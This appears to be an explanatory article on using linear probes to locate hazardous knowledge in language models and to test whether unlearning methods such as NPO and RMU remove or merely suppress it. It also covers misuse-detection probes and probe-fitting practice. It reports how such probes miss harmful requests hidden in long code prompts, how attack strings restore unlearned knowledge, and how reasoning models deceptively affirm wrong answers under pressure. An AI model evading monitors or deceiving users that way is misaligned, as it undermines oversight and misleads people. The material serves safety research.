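# Linear probes for locating hazardous knowledge in language models and measuring unlearning

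## Linear probes, hazardous knowledge and unlearning

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. Safety researchers use linear probes to study hazardous knowledge in language models, meaning knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. A probe can show in which layers of a model this knowledge becomes readable. It can also help check the results of *unlearning*, the practice of removing knowledge from a model after training, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it.

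The mechanics are the same for harmless facts, which are safer to print and easier to control. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people, assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve, and taught two small language models the cities of 108 of them. Suppose one of the 108 is named Velda Orrin and was born in Lisbon. After training, the models complete "Velda Orrin was born in the city of" with "Lisbon".

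### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (some papers write "blocks"). Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP part, a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that for one token

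$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of attention and MLP at layer $\ell$. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's *hidden state*, or activation, at that layer. GPT-2 Small, one of Kaleem's two models, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so an eight-token prompt produces 96 hidden states.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. At any layer, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do this. This persistence complicates unlearning, because removing information from the stream requires either stopping the model from writing it or making another layer cancel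 it.

The output layer multiplies the final hidden state (after a normalising step) by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Velda" cannot depend on the tokens after it. The model needs to have the answer, Lisbon, available at the last token, "of", and Kaleem's probes read the hidden state there.

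### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. They took the activations $h$ at one layer and fitted

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $p$ holds one probability per class, $W$ is a matrix with one row per class and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy small, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, $y$ being the right class for each. The network itself stays frozen. No gradient flows from the probe back into it, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The fitting problem is convex, which rules out getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

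For twelve cities and GPT-2 Small, the probe has 12 × 768 weights and 12 offsets, for a total of 9,228 numbers. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe picks the city whose direction best matches the hidden state. With two classes, the formula reduces to $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is a single direction and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

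A linear probe measures how accessible information is to a linear readout. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error on held-out images fell at almost every block, from 0.94 at the first block they probed to 0.31 at the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layer that feeds it, but it can put that information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Low accuracy at a layer is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the information is absent there.

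The labels also don't have to be the ones the network was trained on. Researchers can fit a probe to any property they can label, which makes the method very flexible but also means that much depends on the choice of label. For example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, label whole prompts by whether they ask for help with a cyberattack. Their simplest probe computes $w \cdot x$ for the hidden state $x$ of every token and averages the results. This adds almost no computation, since the model has already computed the hidden states, and Google now uses probes from this line of work to monitor Gemini. But a model can recognise a request for an attack without knowing how to carry one out, and unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge of how to do it.

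### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a proxy in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They sorted knowledge into levels, from harmless general biology or computer security to working instructions for weapons. They then wrote questions about the expert knowledge in between, which is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous knowledge. They hope that a method that removes this intermediate knowledge will also remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the harmless knowledge intact.

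The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 63.7% on the biology questions, and GPT-4 scored 82.2%.

The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a post on the first release, reports 4,157 questions and describes an unlearning method called CUT. The figures here differ because they come from a later revision of the paper, which replaces CUT with RMU.

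Li and colleagues tested how good a proxy their public questions are by using 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, though it covers only one model and one subject. They also warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because using such knowledge takes planning that a quiz does not test. They reason that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge, but this inference is fragile after unlearning because a model can fail a quiz for reasons other than lacking the knowledge.

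### What unlearning tries to do

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who has trained a model on a dataset and now wants to remove the influence of one part of it, the *forget set*, while keeping that of the rest, the *retain set*. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch produces exactly that model but is usually far too expensive for a large language model, so practical methods adjust the trained model's weights for a comparatively small number of steps.

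With invented facts, researchers can produce the ideal reference model, one that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and fine-tuned existing models on them. To get the reference model, they only had to repeat the fine-tuning without the authors in the forget set. They could then compare its outputs with those of an unlearned model.

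Nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned virology, so the forget set can only be a sample of the subject. Li and colleagues used the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based for biology, and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. They excluded the questions themselves from the training. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on retain text too close to the hazardous subject tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. They had no retrained model for comparison, so they judged success by two scores. Accuracy on WMDP should fall towards 25%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, should stay the same.

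### Gradient difference, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training lowers a loss $L$, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the right next token. The oldest idea in unlearning for language models is to run this backwards on the forget set. *Gradient difference*, one of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tested, adds a counterweight:

$$L_{\mathrm{diff}} = -L(D_{\mathrm{forget}}) + L(D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

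Minimising this loss makes forget-set answers less likely while keeping retain-set answers likely. But the first term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped saying "Lisbon", which damages the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. When they ran the backwards step on its own, general ability quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. Adding a retain loss did not prevent the divergence in a small synthetic experiment.

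Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or *NPO*, borrows from a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here means the answer to forget. Write $r$ for the probability that the current model gives to that answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

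with $\beta$ a positive constant. As $r$ shrinks towards zero the loss shrinks towards zero too, and there it stops. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent except for a weight on each example,

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and fades as the model unlearns that example. How fast it fades depends on $\beta$. Once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ but still about 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Kaleem's experiments. With a small $\beta$, then, NPO goes on pushing an answer down well after it has dropped out of the model's replies.

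In practice, researchers also add a retain loss to NPO. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods on forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, only this combination both kept general ability largely intact and passed a statistical test of whether the model's outputs were similar to the retrained model's. Neither gradient difference nor NPO includes hidden states in its loss, so any change to those states is a by-product.

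*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the hidden states directly. Li and colleagues pick a layer $\ell$ and draw a random unit vector $u$, which they never change afterwards. With $h_\ell(t)$ for the original model's hidden state at token $t$ and $h'_\ell(t)$ for that of the model in training, the forget loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\mathrm{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h'_\ell(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

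where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$ and $c$ sets how long the target vector is. Every token of hazardous text, whatever it means, gets pulled towards the same meaningless point. The retain loss ties the hidden states on harmless text to their old values,

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\mathrm{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h'_\ell(t) - h_\ell(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

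and training minimises $L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}}$. For Zephyr-7B the settings were layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$; for the larger Yi-34B, layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$. Only the MLP weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it change.

The random direction simplifies CUT, which steered hidden states towards those of a novice in the subject. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the vectors longer. Li and colleagues think the later layers cannot process such long vectors. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the overall MMLU score by only one point. But it was imprecise within biology, as accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

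### Suppression and removal

A model whose quiz score drops to chance may no longer encode the tested fact (*removal*), or may still encode it but fail to state it (*suppression*). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, adds an intermediate grade, in which the internal trace is weakened but still present, and reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained without the forget set. According to the survey, suppression protects against an attacker who can only type ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting protects against one who has the weights.

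Kaleem showed how suppression can come about by running NPO on the GPT-2 model that had learned the birth cities, with every layer frozen except the last. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 1.00 to 0.146, not far above the one in twelve expected from guessing. All the forgetting happens in the last layer, which suppresses the answer. The hidden states below it are unchanged, so any probe that could read Velda Orrin's birth city, Lisbon, from them before unlearning still can.

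The frozen layers make this case artificial, since ordinary NPO can change the whole network. But a model can fail to output an answer and still encode it for a more general reason. The output layer is itself a linear readout with weights $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, and softmax depends only on differences between logits. If $W_{\mathrm{out}}v$ has the same value for every token, moving the hidden state along the direction $v$ shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore store the birth city along $v$ without affecting its output, while a probe, which has its own weights, could read it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if $W_{\mathrm{out}}v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of being constant across tokens, the information about the answer that leaks into the output through $v$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$,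 while the amount in the hidden state does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that unlearning produces one. Evidence that it can comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who trained a new output layer on the intermediate hidden states of unlearned models. One of their examples is a question from a news article about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party. The right answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered 2004, but the new output layer, attached at layer 28, still produced 2005. This example shows the pattern in a model whose lower layers nobody had deliberately frozen, but a single question picked as an illustration, with a wrong answer only a year off, does not establish how common the pattern is.

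Removing knowledge can also damage other knowledge in a way that suppressing it does not. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a toy network that squeezes many attributes into a short hidden vector, so the attributes have to share directions. In this network, a linear edit that deletes one attribute's direction also deletes another attribute. If large models pack their knowledge in a similar way, a retain loss will penalise removal and favour suppression.

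Researchers therefore use probes to test at which layers the knowledge is readable and whether it remains readable after unlearning. The layer matters because unlearning may leave earlier layers unchanged. RMU, for example, edited layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B and nothing below them, so any answer that was readable at layer 4 must still be readable there. An answer that was readable only at later layers may not be, because RMU may have damaged the representations those layers need to compute it. Li and colleagues found that their own linear probes scored only slightly above chance at every layer, but they concede that a method that edits three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

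## Deciding what the probe should predict

Li and colleagues' probes, which scored near chance, predicted an answer letter from A to D. Probes trained on the same models to distinguish "virology" from "not virology" would probably have scored near 100%. Both results would be correct, but only the answer-letter probes help show whether the models can still answer the questions.

A *topic probe* predicts whether a text concerns a hazardous subject, while an *answer probe* predicts the correct answer to a question. In the harmless case, a topic probe might separate prompts about birthplaces from prompts about cooking, and an answer probe would predict "Lisbon" for Velda Orrin. The topic probe can succeed even if the model never learned anything about Velda Orrin, because the words "was born in the city of" are enough to identify the topic. A topic probe can therefore stay accurate after unlearning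 removes the knowledge.

RMU may even make the topic easier to read, because it moves only the hidden states of hazardous text towards the fixed vector $c\,u$. Take a probe whose weights are $u$ itself. Since $u$ has length 1, a hidden state that has reached its target gives

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot (c\,u) = c$$

while harmless text gives about the same $u \cdot h$ as before unlearning. If those harmless values lie below $c$, a single threshold separates the two kinds of text. RMU would then have built a topic detector into the edited layer.

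This prediction comes from the loss, and no experiment described here tests it directly, but two analyses of unlearned models fit it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) concludes that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, which it could hardly do if the network no longer distinguished those contexts. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares forget-set words to backdoor triggers, because the model has learned to respond to them with the random target.

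### Probes that flag misuse

Topic probes are more useful for monitoring, where the developer wants to know what a user is asking about, whether or not the model knows the answer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested them in 2025 as a way to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons that takes little compute. Their training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them such attempts and half harmless. Claude models wrote all of them from a document that set out permitted and restricted content. The researchers then disguised some with ciphers, other languages and known jailbreak templates.

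Each prompt has one label but many hidden states, so the researchers had to choose a way of *pooling* the tokens into one score. They tried three:

- The mean probe, like the simplest Gemini probe, averages over all tokens.
- The moving-average probe scores each token's hidden state $h_t$ separately, $s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t)$, keeps a running average $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, and reports the highest value that $m_t$ reaches.
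- The suffix probe adds a question at the end, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads only the hidden state of the last token.

If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt are dangerous, they make up 1% of the mean, and the other 1,980 tokens easily outweigh them. The moving average reaches 97% of a constant token score after five tokens, so a short dangerous passage is enough to trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifier models of several sizes. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The other two probes did better than a classifier using about 2% as much compute as the main model and worse than one using about 9%.

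Pooling also changes what a score means. A linear mean probe detects prompts that look like attacks overall, while a moving-average probe detects prompts in which any short stretch looks like one. When Kramár and colleagues hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts consisting mostly of computer code, the mean probe missed 99% of them. The moving-average probe missed fewer than 2%, but it flagged about 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Neither was good enough, and Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe for further work.

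Their labels are meant to capture intent as well as subject. The harmless class includes what they call hard negatives, legitimate security requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without these examples, a probe could do well just by recognising cybersecurity. Including them encourages the probe to distinguish legitimate requests from attacks, though it may not succeed. The mean probe flagged about 11% of the short hard negatives, compared with 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

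He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found the same weakness in probes for chemical and biological misuse, which raised false alarms over sensitive terms in harmless professional text. They attributed much of this to pooling methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. Their method instead averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, during training, penalises uneven scores on harmless text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful exchanges it caught was 36% higher than for strong earlier probes.

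*False Sense of Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about malicious-prompt probes. It attributes their success to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and finds that they separate malicious from benign text poorly once researchers control for these patterns. Training a probe on "malicious" labels can thus produce one that detects vocabulary. Such a probe would be even less informative about unlearning than one that detects topic, because the words are already present in the token embeddings before the first layer.

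### What a four-way answer probe reads

The four-way probe's labels identify correct answers only by their position in the list, so it may be less of an improvement than it looks. For example, one harmless question asks where Velda Orrin was born and offers Cairo, Lisbon, Oslo and Rome. Another, adapted from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), asks what colour corn is and offers grey, yellow, blue and pink. The label is B for both, although Lisbon and yellow have nothing in common except that each is the right answer and comes second in its list.

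Li and colleagues trained their probe on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. A direction that represents Lisbon is no help with a question about corn. To do well on new questions, the probe needs a direction that the hidden states share whenever B is right, whatever the question is about. As an idealisation, write the hidden state at the end of a question as

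$$h = f + s$$

where $f$ depends on the facts in the question and $s$ depends only on which option the model has picked. Across unrelated questions $f$ carries no information about the letter, so a probe can succeed only through $s$. If unlearning wipes out $s$ and leaves $f$ untouched, the expected score is 25%, even though the model still encodes every fact.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* describes two steps in answering such a question: the model must find the right phrase and then map it to its letter. The second step, called *symbol binding*, is a separate skill. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) credits a model with this skill if its answers don't depend on the order of the options. Models at the time varied widely in this skill, and those trained on code did well.

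Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used probes to find out when each step happens. They trained four-way probes on school science questions for two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the hidden states at several points after the last option. The second option is normally labeled B, so a probe could be reading either the option's position or its letter. They therefore shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place, and scored the same probes against both position and letter without retraining them.

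Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the *position* of the winning option in the middle layers, but they failed completely on its new letter. At the tokens just before the answer, the late-layer probes identified the letter almost perfectly but no longer identified the position. These models seem to pick an option as soon as they have read the list and attach the letter later. Whether a four-way probe detects position or letter therefore depends on the token as well as the label.

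Wong and colleagues studied ordinary models, so applying their result to unlearning is an inference. A model has to recall the fact, pick the matching option and bind it to a letter, and damage at any of these steps lowers the score of a probe for the letter. RMU is especially likely to damage the later steps, because it distorts the hidden states of all hazardous text, including the options. A score near chance on an RMU model could therefore mean either that the facts are gone or that the model still holds them but can no longer choose between options.

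Experiments on unlearned models confirm that a model's ability to pick the right letter can differ from its ability to produce the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested an attack that places an optimised string of tokens before each question. The attack brought accuracy almost back to its original level when they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but helped little when they scored the text of the answers instead. It may have restored the model's ability to pick letters more than its knowledge of the facts. The string may also have contained information about the right letters, as Feng and colleagues suspect.

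Scores above chance can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues turned the TOFU profiles of fictitious authors into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have included the answers. Yet fine-tuning significantly raised its accuracy on the held-out questions, so the questions must contain cues that make the answers easier to guess. A probe trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half could rely on similar cues.

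One improvement is to replace the four letters with a label that means the same thing for every question. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe on the hidden state at the end of each option, with a yes-or-no label for whether the model would choose that option. Without retraining, the probe picked the right option every time from the middle layers onwards on questions that ask for a colour already stated in the prompt. Because the label doesn't involve letters, damage to symbol binding would not affect this probe.

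It still predicts which answer the model selects, using the model's own choices as labels. In an accurate model, these choices nearly always match the answer key. After unlearning they may not, and a probe trained on them could score highly even if the model gets every question wrong. Measuring surviving knowledge therefore requires labels from the answer key.

### Shared attributes and quantities

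The birth-city label avoids the problem of selection because the prompt has no options to choose between. Kaleem put all the prompts about each person in either the training set or the test set, so the probe has to predict Velda Orrin's city without having trained on any prompt about that person. It can do this because "Lisbon" means the same for everyone born there, so a direction learned from other people also works for Orrin. The probe can succeed only if the model has connected the name to the city. Kaleem used such probes to distinguish models that hid the cities from models that had never learned them.

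This design requires control over the facts. Kaleem spread the cities evenly among invented names, so a name is unlikely to hint at a city. With real people, a probe could guess Moscow from a Russian name, and would still do so after the model had lost the fact. The probe also needs an attribute that many subjects share, with several examples of each value. A benchmark like WMDP doesn't supply such a label because each question has its own set of options. Probing for birth cities also doesn't measure whether the model knows other facts about the same people.

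For a number, such as a year of birth, the natural choice is regression. The probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and fitting it means making the squared error $(y - \hat{y})^2$ small. This treats 2004 as nearly right when the answer is 2005, whereas a classifier with one class per year would count it as simply wrong. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

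where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

A probe can reach a high $R^2$ even when the model doesn't know the exact values. Suppose the birth years are spread evenly over two centuries and the model knows only the right half-century for each person. The best prediction is then the middle of that half-century. The variance of an even spread grows with the square of its width, so $R^2 = 1 - (50/200)^2 \approx 0.94$, even though the typical error is more than a decade. If unlearning removed the exact years and left the half-centuries, the score would hardly fall. Researchers who want to know whether the exact year survives should report how often the prediction falls within, say, a year of the truth.

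### Probing for a behaviour

The same choice of label arises when unlearning targets a behaviour. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The models often answered correctly when given only a question, but they frequently affirmed a wrong answer when the user stated one and the system prompt made agreeing with the user the goal.

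One of the methods they tested, *counterfactual distillation*, trains a model to respond under this pressure as it did to the bare question. It cut the rate of deceptive answers on held-out questions from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model. Tang and Khanna then used probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token, at every eighth layer, to see what had changed inside the models.

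The first probe predicted whether a prompt included pressure. Its accuracy was 0.99 before unlearning and 0.93 to 0.99 afterwards, which shows that the models still represent the pressure. But prompts with and without pressure contain different text, so a probe would score well on almost any model that processes its prompt. The result therefore can't show that the tendency to deceive survived unlearning.

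It also does not show that the models still use the context properly. After the same training, QwQ's written reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in 34% of samples, down from 99.8%. Each model kept only 2 of the 30 secrets its system prompt told it to keep, while the original models had kept 27 and 28. A probe can therefore detect information that has largely stopped influencing the model's behavior.

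The geometry of the hidden states was more informative than the accuracy. Tang and Khanna took the direction from the average unpressured hidden state to the average pressured one. At layer 8, this direction barely changed. At layer 56, the average position of QwQ's pressured prompts along the original direction moved from +176 to −171. They interpret this as a shift in the later layers that counteracts the pressure, and suggest it explains why ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples raised QwQ's rate of flagged answers from 1.1% back to 65.2%. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by directly reversing the shift.

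The second probe predicted something much closer to the behaviour itself: whether the original model would give in on a given question. Tang and Khanna report the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen question on which the model gives in above one on which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Before any unlearning, the probe reached at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on the DeepSeek model. It predicted so poorly that a low score after unlearning would have been uninformative, and Tang and Khanna rightly drew no conclusion about whether a precursor of giving in had survived. Before using any label to judge unlearning, researchers need to check that a probe can predict it in the original model.

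| Label | Question the probe answers | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous or harmless subject | Do the hidden states reveal what the text is about? | A high score means the model knows the subject's facts. |
| Misuse or legitimate request | Do the hidden states separate attacks from the harmless requests in the training data? | A high score means the probe detects intent, when it may detect keywords. |
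| Letter of the correct option | Has the model picked the right option and marked its letter or position in a way common to all questions? | A score near chance means the facts are gone. |
| Whether one option is correct | Does the model mark right options in a common way as it reads them? | A low score means the facts are gone, when selection may have failed. |
| Shared attribute, such as birth city | Is the attribute linearly readable for people the probe has not seen? | The result extends to other facts about the same people. |
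| Continuous quantity, such as birth year | Is the approximate value linearly readable? | A high $R^2$ means the model knows exact values. |
| Prompt condition, such as pressure or none | Do the hidden states differ between two kinds of prompt? | A high score after unlearning means the behaviour survived. |
| Later behaviour, such as giving in | Do the hidden states predict what the model will do? | A low score after unlearning means removal, even if the score was low before. |

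## Training the probe and reading its accuracy

Once researchers have chosen a label, they train and test a probe in six steps:

1. Choose the token whose hidden state the probe will use, or a way of pooling several tokens.
2. Run every prompt through the frozen model and save the hidden states at each layer.
3. Divide the facts, rather than the prompts, into a training part and a test part.
4. Standardise each coordinate of the hidden states, using averages from the training part only.
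5. Choose the strength of regularisation by cross-validation inside the training part, and choose the layer the same way if only one matters.
6. Fit the final probe on the whole training part and score it once on the test part.

### Extracting the hidden states

Kaleem applies the probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that probes work better when they always use the same position. In a chat model, though, the prompt ends with several template tokens that introduce the reply, and any of them could carry the information the probe needs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem, therefore tunes the choice of token along with the layer and the regularisation.

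The first token can distort an average of hidden states over all tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state at the first position has a norm of about 3,000, compared with about 87 elsewhere. Attention heads use this position as a default target, known as an *attention sink*. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Its contribution to the average has a norm of about 375 in an eight-token prompt and 250 in a twelve-token prompt, so the largest differences between averages could reflect prompt length. Leaving out the first position avoids this.

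Software can also return the wrong vector without raising an error. According to *ICA Lens* (2026), the Hugging Face library returns GPT-2 Small's last hidden state after the final normalisation, but takes the earlier ones straight from the residual stream. A jump in probe accuracy at the last layer could therefore come from the normalisation.

Kaleem found two more silent bugs in an unpublished earlier version of the birth-city study. The first came from batching. Prompts in a batch must have the same length, so the software padded the shorter ones with dummy tokens on the left. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and the Hugging Face code counts the dummy tokens as positions unless the user supplies the correct position numbers. With five dummy tokens in front, GPT-2 processes a prompt as if it began at the sixth position.

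For one prompt, the model gave the right city a probability of 99.9% when Kaleem ran it alone and 1.9% in a padded batch. Measured accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.38 on the forget set and to 0.33 on the retain set. Anyone looking only at the forget set could have mistaken this drop for partly successful unlearning, although the model had not yet undergone any. Counting positions from the first real token restored both scores to 1.0, and Kaleem then had to select all the unlearned models again.

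The other bug was an extra start-of-text token. Kaleem added it to the prompts when extracting hidden states, but it was absent during fine-tuning and when Kaleem scored the models' answers. The probes and the behavioural tests therefore tested the models on different inputs. Kaleem does not report how much this changed the probe scores.

Both bugs are easy to check for. Researchers can run a few prompts individually and in a padded batch, and confirm the hidden states agree up to rounding error. They can also print the exact tokens the model receives during extraction and scoring, and compare them.

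### Splitting by fact

Kaleem wrote six training prompts for each person, such as "was born in the city of" and "grew up in". Suppose a random split puts five of Velda Orrin's prompts in the training part and one in the test part. The probe can then learn to answer Lisbon whenever a hidden state encodes Orrin's name. It would get the test prompt right even on a model that had never learned where Orrin was born. Splitting by person prevents this by keeping all of a person's prompts in the same part.

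The same problem arises whenever examples share text. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses pairs of examples built on the same question, one about an immediate outcome and one about a long-term outcome. It always keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split, because the probe could otherwise exploit their shared wording.

WMDP needs similar care, because two biology questions that Li and colleagues drew from the same research paper may test closely related facts. A random half-and-half split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping all questions from the same paper in the same set would be safer.

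A single train-test split wastes data when there are few facts. Kaleem therefore divides the people into four groups, or folds, and scores each fold with a probe trained only on prompts about people in the other three. Kaleem repeats this three times with different folds, and chooses the regularisation by cross-validating within each training set, again keeping each person's prompts together.

### Standardising and regularising

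Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a complete recipe for a two-class probe. For each coordinate $j$ of the hidden state, they compute the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ over the training examples and replace $h_j$ with

$$x_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

They apply the same $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ to the test examples, so nothing about the test data influences the fit. With labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, they then minimise

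$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is an L2 or *ridge* penalty, which keeps the weights small.

Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum. If some $w$ and $b$ separate the training classes perfectly, doubling both keeps every prediction right and lowers the loss, so the optimiser can keep enlarging them without limit. Perfect separation is usually possible when hidden states have more coordinates than there are training examples, because a linear probe can then fit almost any labels, including random ones.

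Gao and colleagues tried several values of the penalty $\lambda$ and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on separate validation examples. Across six models and six datasets, this raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 points compared with a fixed penalty. A researcher who uses the default penalty may therefore miss a weak signal.

The penalty also makes the scale of each coordinate matter. A coordinate that varies by only 0.01 needs a weight of 100 to change the probe's score by 1. The penalty for that weight is 10,000 times the penalty for a weight of 1, so the trained probe will tend to make little use of the coordinate, however informative it is. Standardising puts all coordinates on the same scale.

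RMU could cause an extreme form of this problem. If it succeeds in pulling the hidden states for all hazardous text towards one long vector, the states for different questions become large and differ only by small variations around a large constant. A penalised probe trained on the raw values may not detect these differences. Standardising the values subtracts the constant and enlarges the variations.

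Large activations can also prevent the optimiser from reaching the minimum. The curvature of the loss along each coordinate grows with the square of that coordinate's size, and gradient descent must take steps small enough for the most sharply curved one. If one coordinate is 100 times as large as the others, learning the weights of the others can take about 10,000 times as many steps. Solvers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, before those weights have converged.

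FUN MOOC's *Forgot to add standard scaler*, a note from a machine-learning course, gives a rule of thumb for feature scales. One feature can range from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 10 without trouble, but a range of 0 to 100,000 can stop the solver from converging. Language models also produce features with such uneven scales. *ICA Lens*, which uses a different algorithm, reports slow or unstable fitting on raw activations and links it to a few outlier coordinates and attention-sink tokens. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 made the fitting more stable.

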